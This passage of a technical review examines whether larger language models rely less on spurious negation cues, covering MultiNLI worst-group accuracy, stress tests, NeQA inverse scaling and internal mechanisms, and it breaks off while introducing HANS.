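The benchmark counts a hypothesis as negated if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", which Gururangan and colleagues had found to be strong signs of contradiction. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of such a word gives six groups. Outside researchers can't compute group scores on MultiNLI's official test set, because it is accessible only through online leaderboards. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public training and development sets, removed pairs without a consensus label, and shuffled the rest into training (50%), validation (20%) and test (30%) sets. The large test set leaves enough rare examples to measure. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give an example from each group, and LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness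 is in the Details*, list the counts:

| Label | Negation word | Example hypothesis | Training pairs | Share of training | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | no | "he sat the entire time and didn't move" | 57,498 | 27.9% | 34,597 |
| Contradiction | yes | "there is no golf course available anywhere around" | 11,158 | 5.4% | 6,655 |
| Entailment | no | "the patients have time and interest, unlike emergency physicians" | 67,376 | 32.7% | 40,496 |
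| Entailment | yes | "he realised that the lawyer had no idea" | 1,521 | 0.7% | 886 |
| Neutral | no | "going to disneyland is every child's dream" | 66,630 | 32.3% | 39,930 |
| Neutral | yes | "drew replied that he had never raced him" | 1,992 | 1.0% | 1,148 |

Entailment with negation is the rarest group. The three labels are equally common overall, but 76% of the 14,671 training hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. The cue is stronger and rarer here than in Williams and colleagues' count, which used a broader definition of negation. Under the narrow definition, the pair in the first row of the table counts as having no negation, because "didn't" is not one of the four words.

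The benchmark reports two scores. If group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> test examples, *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the model's label for example *i* and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the correct one, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{average}} = \sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \mathrm{acc}_g$$

where *w*<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the data. The two scores can come far apart. Imagine a model that reads every pair perfectly unless the hypothesis contains one of the four words, in which case it always answers "contradiction". It would be wrong on 2,034 of the 123,712 test pairs, for an average accuracy of 98.4% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

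Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base until it labelled 99.9% of the training pairs correctly. On the test set, its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. The model clearly doesn't rely only on the four negation words, but its error rate on the worst group is about twice its average error rate.

Worst-group accuracy measures reliance on negation only indirectly, because it counts all errors alike. Labeling an entailment that contains "never" as neutral lowers accuracy as much as labeling it a contradiction, although reliance on the cue would predict only the second error. Entailments with negation may also be hard for other reasons, such as more complicated sentences. Other tests are needed to show whether a model understands how negation changes a sentence's meaning.

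The training method can change worst-group accuracy a lot without any change in model size. Sagawa and colleagues also trained BERT-base with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which tries to reduce the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are) of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. With training stopped early, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. The gain of almost 12 points in worst-group accuracy is a useful comparison for the effects of size. Group DRO needs to know which group each training example belongs to, so it works only for cues that someone has already identified.

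### BERT models with 2 to 12 layers

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested BERT models of different sizes under ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss and ignores the groups. In one series they varied the depth from 2 to 12 layers in steps of two. In the other they varied the width, the length of the vector that represents each token, using 128, 256, 512 and 768. They ran each series once from pretrained weights and once from random weights.

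Pham and colleagues trained all the BERT models for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same learning rate and other settings. By the end, the models fitted all or nearly all of the training data. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged each group's error, the percentage of wrong answers, over the last ten epochs. They also repeated runs on reshuffled data, keeping the group proportions the same, to obtain 95% confidence intervals.

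Worst-group error on MultiNLI fell steadily with both depth and width in pretrained models. Size made almost no difference in models trained from random weights, which had higher errors than the pretrained models. Pham and colleagues plot the errors by size without listing them, but they report a worst-group accuracy of 67.5% for ordinary training on MultiNLI, close to the figure from Sagawa and colleagues.

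The largest model in the experiment has the dimensions of BERT-base, about 110 million parameters, so the trend covers only models that are small by today's standards. It also does not establish the paper's stronger claim that larger pretrained models are often less susceptible to spurious correlations. Larger BERT models are generally more accurate on average, and a model that makes fewer errors everywhere will usually make fewer on the worst group too, even if it relies on negation as much as a smaller model does. To separate reduced reliance on negation from general improvement, we need to compare the fall in worst-group error with the fall in average error.

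### Encoders larger than BERT-base

Izmailov and colleagues report average and worst-group accuracy for BERT and DeBERTa, a later encoder from Microsoft, in base and large sizes. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs with ordinary training, and also trained a BERT-base from random weights. The table adds the gap between the two accuracies and the ratio of worst-group error to average error, both calculated from their figures.

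| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (points) | Worst-group error ÷ average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | 59.1% | 26.0% | 33.1 | 1.8 |
| BERT-base | 82.3% | 66.1% | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| BERT-large | 84.6% | 70.6% | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.9% | 80.4% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.2% | 81.2% | 9.0 | 1.9 |

Pretraining matters most. BERT-base gets 26% on its worst group without pretraining and 40 points more with it. The 26% is worse than guessing, which can only happen if something in the examples leads the model to the wrong label, so it is good evidence that the model without pretraining relies on cues.

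Model size has a smaller and less consistent effect than model family. BERT-large is three times the size of BERT-base and beats it by 4.5 points on the worst group, but DeBERTa-large beats DeBERTa-base by only 0.8, which is within the sampling error for a group of 886 examples. DeBERTa-base beats BERT-base by 14.3 points. The two families differ in both architecture and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't show which is responsible for the gain.

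Whether the larger models rely less on negation depends on which of the last two columns one uses, the gap or the ratio. The gap between average and worst-group error shrinks from 16.2 points for BERT-base to 9.0 for DeBERTa-large, but worst-group error is always just under twice the average error. Moving from BERT-base to BERT-large removes 13% of the errors both overall and in the worst group, as one would expect if the larger model were simply better at the task. If it had specifically learned to rely less on words like "never", the worst group should have improved more than the rest. Group DRO lowers the ratio to 1.2 at the size of BERT-base, so the ratio can change. It is an imperfect measure, and Izmailov and colleagues report no variation between runs for these comparisons, but the proportional improvement is a reason to doubt that size has a particular effect on reliance on this cue.

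Izmailov and colleagues also looked at where in the model the problem lies. They kept each fine-tuned model fixed, threw away its last layer (the classifier that turns the model's internal representation into a label), and trained a new one on a small set with equally many examples from each of the six groups. This method is called deep feature reweighting. Worst-group accuracy rose for every model:

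| Model | Before | After a new last layer | Negation word detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| BERT-large | 70.6% | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| DeBERTa-base | 80.4% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| DeBERTa-large | 81.2% | 84.8% | 68.3% |

BERT's representations therefore contain information about the right answer that its own classifier doesn't use properly. The larger model of each family still does better after the repair, so its advantage comes partly from its representations.

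The last column shows how accurately a similar classifier detected whether the hypothesis contained one of the four negation words, for the group where detection was least accurate. The word is harder to detect in the larger model of each family, and much harder in DeBERTa-large. This is at best suggestive evidence that larger models discard the cue, because a model needs to process "no" to understand the hypothesis and may have combined the word with the rest of the sentence by the last layer.

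### Whether scaling needs balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues asked whether the benefit of model size depends on how the class labels are balanced in the training data. They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 million to 109 million parameters, with three seeds each and no early stopping. They concluded that scaling pretrained models usually improves worst-group accuracy, but only with an appropriate balancing method.

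MultiNLI can't be used to test the second half of that claim because its classes are already balanced. On this dataset, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy increased greatly with model size. They mention gains of up to 40 points for models that don't fit all their training data, but don't say which dataset the largest gain comes from.

The condition comes from the other datasets LaBonte and colleagues tested. In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic, and non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one. The cue is whether the comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. Across the same five BERT models, larger size did not improve worst-group accuracy, and sometimes lowered it, when the classes were unbalanced or the researchers balanced them in the wrong way. For example, when they repeated toxic comments more often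 during training, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. They suspect that the models overfitted to the small group of repeated examples.

MultiNLI has balanced classes but unbalanced groups. Each label makes up a third of the data, while entailments with negation make up 0.7%. Balancing the classes prevents the problem of a model favouring the most common label, but it does not remove the association between "never" and contradiction.

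LaBonte and colleagues attribute the benefit of scale on MultiNLI to the difficulty of the data, since none of their BERT models reached 100% training accuracy. The results of Sagawa and colleagues make that explanation doubtful, at least for BERT-base. When they stopped training early, the model had 91.5% accuracy on the training set and 66.0% on the worst test group. Training it to 99.9% accuracy on the training set left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.7%.

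### Why larger image classifiers did worse

Other experiments found the opposite effect of size. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image datasets to study overparameterized models, which are more than large enough to fit every training example. In CelebA, a model has to tell whether a person has blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, it has to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds appear against a water background.

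They trained the models on a reweighted objective, which divides the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data, so that every group counts equally. Applied to MultiNLI, this would make one entailment with negation count as much as 44 entailments without. The results on the images were:

| Dataset | What grew | Smaller model's worst-group error | Larger models' worst-group error |
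|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | network width, from 1 to 96 | 25.6% (width 1) | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | random features, from 1 to 10,000 | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell with model size on both datasets. The larger models labelled the rare training examples perfectly but failed on new examples from the same groups, which suggests they had memorized the training examples.

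Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that large models, which can fit all their training data, tend towards the solution that requires less memorization. A model can learn the real feature (the bird) and memorize the examples where that feature is hard to make out, or it can learn the cue (the background) and memorize the exceptions. The second solution requires less memorization if the exceptions are rare and the cue is easier to read than the real feature. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, and the reweighting heavily penalizes errors on them, so it has to learn the real feature.

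A simulation with 3,000 artificial examples supported this. When the cue agreed with the label in 90% of examples and was much less noisy than the real feature, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. Larger models did best when the researchers replaced the cue with noise or when the groups were of equal size.

The conflict with the BERT results is smaller than it looks, because the training objectives differ. Sagawa and colleagues also trained image models without reweighting, and worst-group error was then poor at every size. Pham and colleagues repeated these experiments with ordinary training and found that larger size did no harm, although error on Waterbirds remained at around 50%. Under ordinary training, then, the two groups of researchers agree that size does not make things worse. What larger models lost in the 2020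 experiments was the benefit of reweighting. (LaBonte and colleagues describe those experiments as ordinary training on unbalanced classes, but the harmful effect of size appeared with the reweighted objective.)

The experiments also differ in pretraining. The 2020 experiments enlarged either an image network trained from scratch or a layer on top of a fixed pretrained network. Pham and colleagues' pretrained BERT models and those of Izmailov and colleagues were pretrained at full size, so a larger model started the task with more knowledge of language. This probably makes the real feature easier to learn, and may let a model learn from the rare entailments with negation instead of memorizing them. The BERT models that started from random weights didn't improve with size.

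The cue is also much rarer in MultiNLI, where only 7% of training hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, while every picture in Waterbirds has a background. A model that followed those words would still need another way to label the other 93%. By the memorization argument, negation in MultiNLI should therefore be a milder case than the backgrounds in Waterbirds. However, hypotheses contain other cues, and the argument comes from models much simpler than BERT.

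Some evidence suggests that reweighting doesn't help large models on MultiNLI either. In the original benchmark, BERT-base scored 64.8% on its worst group when trained with equal numbers of examples from each group, compared with 66.4% with ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues found a larger drop, from 67.5% to 62.0%. These drops are consistent with the memorization account, since BERT-base can fit almost all its training data. But neither study varied model size under reweighting on MultiNLI, so the results don't show whether a smaller BERT would have benefited.

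*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that ordinary training involves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that relying on the feature can improve results on data like the training data. The proof concerns regression, but the point also applies to negation, because "never" is evidence of contradiction in MultiNLI's test data. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a model to stop using the word as it gets better at minimizing average loss.

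### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the benchmark to test models the size of BERT. *UNMASK* (2026), which compares methods for reducing reliance on cues, reports worst-group accuracies under ordinary training of 62.1% for BERT and 71.3% for RoBERTa, averaged over three seeds. The standard deviations are 4.1 and 5.0 points, so the nine-point difference between the models is uncertain.

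These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones. *UNMASK* uses MultiNLI's standard development set, where the worst group, neutral examples with negation, has only 87 examples, so each one changes the group's accuracy by 1.1 points. Three of the methods for RoBERTa have the same average, 77.0%, because each gets 67 of the 87 right on average. The lowest of six scores also tends to be too low when the groups are small, since it is often from a group that scored low by chance. The test set that Sagawa and colleagues made has 886 examples in its rarest group and a sampling error of about 1.6 points for BERT-base.

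*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) tests much larger models, Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, after further training on data with planted spurious features, but it does not use MultiNLI's negation groups. The largest model in the studies that do is DeBERTa-large, which has a few hundred million parameters. Its error rate on its worst group is still nearly twice its average error rate.

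## Whether larger models interpret negation or react to the word

A model can mishandle negation in two opposite ways. It can produce a false contradiction, answering "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "not" even though the premise supports the hypothesis. Or it can miss the negation, treating the sentence as if the "not" weren't there. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. A model that ignored the word would produce no false contradictions but would miss every negation that matters, so if larger models produce fewer false contradictions, they don't necessarily understand negation any better.

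### A stress test with "not" in it

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined 100 MultiNLI examples that one of the best models of the time had labelled wrongly. They attributed 13% of the errors to negation words that led the model to answer "contradiction". In one such error, the premise is that enthusiasm for Disney's Broadway production of *The Lion King* is dwindling. The hypothesis is that audiences no longer attend it enthusiastically, which follows from the premise.

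To test for this at scale, they needed a negation that leaves the correct label alone. Adding a statement *T* that is always true to a hypothesis *h* doesn't change what *h* claims about the world, so for any premise *p*

$$(p \Rightarrow h) \iff (p \Rightarrow h \wedge T)$$

and the same holds for contradiction and neutral. They therefore added "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. A model that reacts to "not" should now label many entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions. A companion set adds "and true is true", which has no negation.

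Accuracy fell by 23 points on average for six models that predate BERT. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, later ran the same sets on the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (2020) supplies the figures for BERT-base. All the accuracies below are for the genres that MultiNLI's training data leaves out:

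| Model | Ordinary examples | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.6% | 50.2% | 46.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.7% | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.1% | 56.8% | 57.6% |
| XLNet-large | 89.1% | 68.9% | 59.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.7% | 62.3% | 58.5% |

BERT-large scores 1.5 points higher than BERT-base on the negation set, about the same as its advantage on ordinary examples. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models are more robust than their predecessors. The pretrained models are more accurate under stress, but the added phrase lowers the accuracy of the three large models by 28 to 31 points, compared with 19 for a plain recurrent network.

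These errors don't fit the idea that larger models rely on negation as much as smaller ones do. A model that associates "not" with contradiction would wrongly label more pairs as contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no such increase. The extra errors were pairs wrongly labelled neutral. Aspillaga and colleagues found the same for BERT and XLNet, with entailments mislabelled as neutral making up 93% and 91% of the errors (the paper doesn't make clear whether it counts all errors or only the new ones). RoBERTa's errors were mostly neutral pairs labelled as entailments, which doesn't fit that association either. For BERT-large, the phrase without a negation did slightly more damage than the phrase with one. However, XLNet and RoBERTa lost a further nine and four points to "and false is not true", so the negation may matter somewhat for them.

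Attempts to remove the cue support the same conclusion. According to the 2020 paper on predicate-argument structures, training designed to reduce BERT-base's reliance on hypothesis-only cues raised its accuracy on the hard subset from 77.1% to about 79%, but left its accuracy on the negation set within half a point of 56.1%. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that a model with built-in features for word overlap and negation words, which should have been the easiest to fool, lost little accuracy. The paper suggests that the added phrases disturb models in some other way. When Naik and colleagues retrained the recurrent network with the phrase included in the training data, its accuracy on the negation set rose from 51.4% to 68.9%. Accuracy was only 49.0% when they changed the phrase to "green is not red", so the network had learned to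 disregard only the original phrase.

The negation stress test is therefore weak evidence about how models of any size handle negation. It mostly measures how much an irrelevant clause disrupts a model, and larger encoders, up to about 350 million parameters, were no less affected by such clauses.

### An argument task that BERT seemed to solve

A related task, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, provides better evidence that models exploit "not". A model gets a claim and a reason and has to choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

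In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task with 20 random seeds. The best run scored 77% for BERT-large, three points below the average for untrained people, and 68.5% for BERT-base, so the larger model appeared to reason better.

They then measured how useful individual words are as cues. Suppose that a word *k* occurs in exactly one of the two warrants in *α*<sub>k</sub> of the *n* examples, and that this warrant is the correct one in *c*<sub>k</sub> of them. The word's productivity and coverage are

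$$\pi_k = \frac{c_k}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

A cue's productivity is how often it points to the right answer, and its coverage is how often it is available. "Not", the strongest cue found, had 65% productivity and 66% coverage in the training data. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing elsewhere would score about 60% on that data. On the test set, productivity was only 52%, so the same strategy would score just under 52%. "Not" alone therefore can't explain BERT's score of 77%, and the model must also have used other cues, such as "is", "do", "will not" and "cannot".

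BERT-large reached 71% in its best run when trained on the warrants alone. Adding the reason raised this by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two, so Niven and Kao conclude that cues explain all of the 77% it reached on the full input. This estimate is rough because it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition and assumes the gains add up. Their second experiment is more convincing. They copied every example, negated the claim and swapped the correct answer, so that each warrant was right once and wrong once. BERT-large, trained on the original data, averaged 50.4% on the new test set, and its best run scored 53.3%.

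A model scores exactly half if it chooses the same warrant whether the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly" or "Google is not a harmful monopoly". On one task, BERT-large seems to have used negations in the warrants as cues while missing the one in the claim. Niven and Kao also found that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did on the examples that were easy for it, and had apparently learned when to ignore the word in favour of subtler patterns. So the stronger model relied less on the obvious cue without understanding the argument any better. Niven and Kao did not test BERT-base on the modified examples.

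### Negations that change the answer

Ordinary NLI data is poorly suited to detecting missed negations. According to *ScoNe* (2023), Hossain and colleagues found that negation is rare in language understanding benchmarks and often doesn't affect the label. In 2020 they built a set of 4,500 pairs in which it does, by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both in examples from SNLI, MultiNLI and the older RTE collection. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes and uses this set. In one pair, "They watched me constantly for weeks" entails "They did not leave me on my own for weeks". A model will get this wrong if it misses the "not" or treats it as a sign of contradiction.

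Hossain and colleagues found that BERT-like models did worse on examples with negation than on those without, even after fine-tuning on the task. Larger encoders do somewhat better on a related test. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) pairs a context sentence with a target sentence that has a hidden word, and adds a negation to one of them so that repeating a word from the context would be wrong. BERT-base repeated the word almost as often as it did without the negation. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large each did better than their base versions, and RoBERTa-large cut the repetitions by more than half, but none of the four models came close to zero.

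Truong and colleagues prompted decoder models from the GPT-Neo series and its relative GPT-J, which run from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and from Meta's OPT series, which covers much the same range. They also tested GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and two models fine-tuned to follow instructions, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3) and Google's 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5-XXL. Besides Hossain and colleagues' three sets, they used NaN-NLI, where the negation covers only part of the sentence ("Not all people have had the opportunities you have had"), and MoNLI, where it reverses an inference between general and specific words. For example, owning a dog entails owning a mammal, but not owning a dog doesn't entail not owning a mammal.

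Up to 6 billion parameters, model size had almost no effect on accuracy on the NLI sets, which was mostly at or below chance. The larger models are compared below. "With hint" means that the prompt also stated that the question requires reasoning about negation.

| Test set | Chance | GPT-J (6 billion) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with hint | FLAN-T5-XXL with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
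| SNLI, negated | 33% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| MultiNLI, negated | 33% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% | 35.4% |
| RTE, negated | 50% | 21.1% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| NaN-NLI | 33% | 29.8% | 46.9% | 64.7% | 68.2% | 37.6% |
| MoNLI | 50% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

Instruction tuning mattered far more than size. GPT-3 has about 29 times as many parameters as GPT-J but is still near chance on three of the five sets, while InstructGPT does 18 to 37 points better than GPT-3 on four of the five. Truong and colleagues say that FLAN-T5-XXL beats GPT-3 on most NLI tasks despite being a sixteenth of its size, but in their results it does so on only two of these five sets. They also warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows what InstructGPT was trained on, so its training data may have included very similar tasks.

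These scores don't show whether the models struggle with negation or with NLI in general. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that prompted decoders of that generation did little better than chance on ordinary NLI too, and they report no scores for the same pairs without the added "not". MoNLI is the exception to the gains from instruction tuning. The hint made InstructGPT worse there, and Truong and colleagues suspect that the model draws the same dog-to-animal inference in the negated sentence, where the valid inference runs the other way. If so, the model misses the negation even though it otherwise does the task fairly well.

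Larger models did worse at completing negated sentences, a pattern called inverse scaling. For example, a model should not continue "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" with "medicine". Truong and colleagues measured the share of each model's top predictions, weighted by the model's confidence, that appeared on a list of wrong answers. The 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo had the lowest share. The share was 8.3% for GPT-J, 17.2% for GPT-3 and 19.5% for InstructGPT, so instruction tuning made performance slightly worse on this test.

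### Why more knowledge can lower the score

In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. NeQA, a set of 1,718 multiple-choice questions with a negation, was one of the first-round winners. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. They took existing questions and inserted a negation by rule, so that a formerly wrong option became the right answer. For example, "Pushing on a pedal is an example of" has the answer "force", and "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of" has the answer "speed". Some of the questions are less natural, such as "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage".

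In tests of four families of decoders (GPT-3, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 Text Series, Cohere and Jurassic) with three prompts, the effect of model size depended on both the family and the prompt. Three of the four families got worse with size when the prompt contained only the question, but all four got better when it also contained solved examples with the reasoning written out. As the prompts became more helpful, GPT-3 went from inverse scaling (worse with size) to a U-shaped curve (worse, then better) to steady improvement. The instruction-tuned series was already U-shaped with the question-only prompt.

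Their explanation is that the task combines two skills, answering the original question and understanding the negation. The first improves steadily with size, while the second stays low and then rises sharply. A simplified calculation shows how this produces a U. Let *q* be the probability that a model answers the original question correctly and *r* the probability that it switches to the other option when the question is negated, and assume that switching doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

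$$A = qr + (1-q)(1-r), \qquad \frac{\partial A}{\partial q} = 2r - 1$$

A model that never switches its answer when a question is negated has *r* = 0 and scores 1 − *q*. If it answers 60% of the original questions correctly, it gets 40% of the negated ones right, and at 90% it gets only 10%. Learning more facts lowers the score when *r* is below one half and raises it when *r* is above one half.

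Inverse scaling on NeQA therefore doesn't mean that larger models pay less attention to "not", since a more knowledgeable model can score lower than another that misses negations equally often. The same probably applies to the sentence completions, because a small model that has never learned that ibuprofen is a medicine is unlikely to say so by mistake. Zhang and colleagues made the effect easier to see by drawing their 100 test questions from those on which larger models clearly did better before the questions were negated. With so few questions, each accuracy score has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

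McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, lists four possible causes of inverse scaling across 11 datasets from the contest. One is that a model does an easy distractor task instead of the harder real one. This fits NeQA well, because answering the question without its negation is such a task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested models up to Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, on the contest's tasks, and the trend reversed on six of the eleven. With one solved example in the prompt, every task that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat.

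More recent work has changed how models are trained instead of making them larger. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that continuing the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter Llama on text chosen for its negations raised its NeQA accuracy from 38% to 45%, just above the 44% of a Cohere model six times as large. The paper suggests that this kind of training can do more than scaling. But both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, where a higher score can simply mean that a model knows fewer answers. The best 3-billion-parameter model supports the claim much more strongly, with 73% against a previous record of 71%.

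### Current models

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked models factual, logical and visual questions with and without a negation. They avoided most of the problem with knowledge by looking only at questions a model had first answered correctly, and counted how often its answer changed. For example, "What is not the capital of Spain?" should no longer get the answer "Madrid". In the table, the averages for Llama and OLMo cover only the four benchmarks without images, and the others cover six.

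| Model | Correct on original questions | Answers changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.2% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |

Google's Gemma 3 is the only family here with several sizes. Its larger models generally changed their answers more often when a question was negated, and on five of the six benchmarks every increase in size raised the rate. This is the clearest evidence that larger models miss fewer negations, but even the 27-billion-parameter model repeated its original answer more than a third of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model, did worse than that and no better than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.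 Some of the repetitions may be reasonable, since a person asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might well suspect a typing error.

The trend may not hold outside this kind of question. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tested Google's medical version of Gemma on questions about chest X-rays with negated answer options. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy from 24% to 31% on one set of images but lowered it from 70% to 15% on another. Newer training can also outweigh size. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave two decoders ten solved examples and asked them to copy the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 succeeded 76% of the time, while the older, larger GPT-J succeeded 57% of the time.

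Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words like "probably". Asking whether a conclusion is "not correct" instead of "incorrect" changed accuracy by up to 64 points, though the two questions mean the same thing. Part of the reason may be that "Is it not probable that...?" sounds like an invitation to agree. Most of the models also tended to answer "Yes" or tended to answer "No" whatever the question, with or without a negation. A researcher who tried only one wording could mistake this bias for a reaction to the negation or for insensitivity to it.

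### What happens inside the models

Researchers can also look inside a model for effects of negation that don't show in its answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six openly available decoders on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and on the same prompts without the negation. A model passed if it scored the right answer above the right answer to the other version. The six models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet for more than 95% of the pairs, the negation shifted the scores in the right direction, though often not far enough to produce the right answer.

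Zhou and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to attention, the mechanism that carries information from one position in the text to another. A decoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and in the later layers attention pushed the scores back towards "bird". When they blocked attention in all layers after a certain point, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. For Llama 3.1 it rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and for Mistral from 45.2% to 65.9%. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each model on the same prompts that they report. Accuracy also stayed far below that on positive prompts, so the shortcut explains only some of the errors. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can process a negation correctly and then answer as if it hadn't.

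Across OLMo-2's pretraining checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then partly recovered and levelled off, while the model responded to negation from an early stage. This curve resembles the U-shaped one on NeQA, but over training time instead of model size. Zhou and colleagues believe the shortcut arises because the model learns associations between words first, and these then compete with the negation.

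The two studies disagree about how a model arrives at a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that middle layers build a representation of the negated phrase itself, for example by promoting "solid" for "not gas". They saw this kind of promotion in more than 80% of examples, and active suppression of the original concept in just over 30%. Yoon and colleagues found that the model mainly suppresses the original answer and promotes a default answer of the same type, such as "Paris" for a capital city. This mechanism left models prone to two kinds of error. The more confident a model was in the original answer, such as "Madrid", the more often it repeated that answer, because the suppression was too weak. Models also did worse when the default answer was the same as the original answer.

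The disagreement may come from the prompts. "Not gas" has a natural opposite that a model can represent directly, whereas "not the capital of Spain" could refer to any other city. Both groups studied models of similar size. Zhou and colleagues examined the internals of decoders with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Yoon and colleagues those of decoders with 4 to 12 billion. Neither group examined the internals of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so we don't know whether it changes its answers more often because the suppression is stronger or because the shortcut is weaker.

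## Fine-tuned encoders of different sizes on HANS

Most of the evidence on whether larger models rely less on cues concerns word overlap, and much of it comes from one stress test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to detect models that answer "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. Researchers fine-tune a model on MultiNLI, then test it on HANS without further training. The results matter for negation and hypothesis-only cues only if a model that stops relying on one cue also tends to stop relying on others, which needs a separate argument.

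### Three heuristics and thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models follow three rules of thumb, each of which is right for some sentence pairs and wrong for others:

| Heuristic | Rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
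| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules are nested, since a clause of the premise is also a run of consecutive words from it, and any such run is made up of the premise's words. To keep the results separate, McCoy and colleagues excluded from each part any pair that also falls under a narrower rule.

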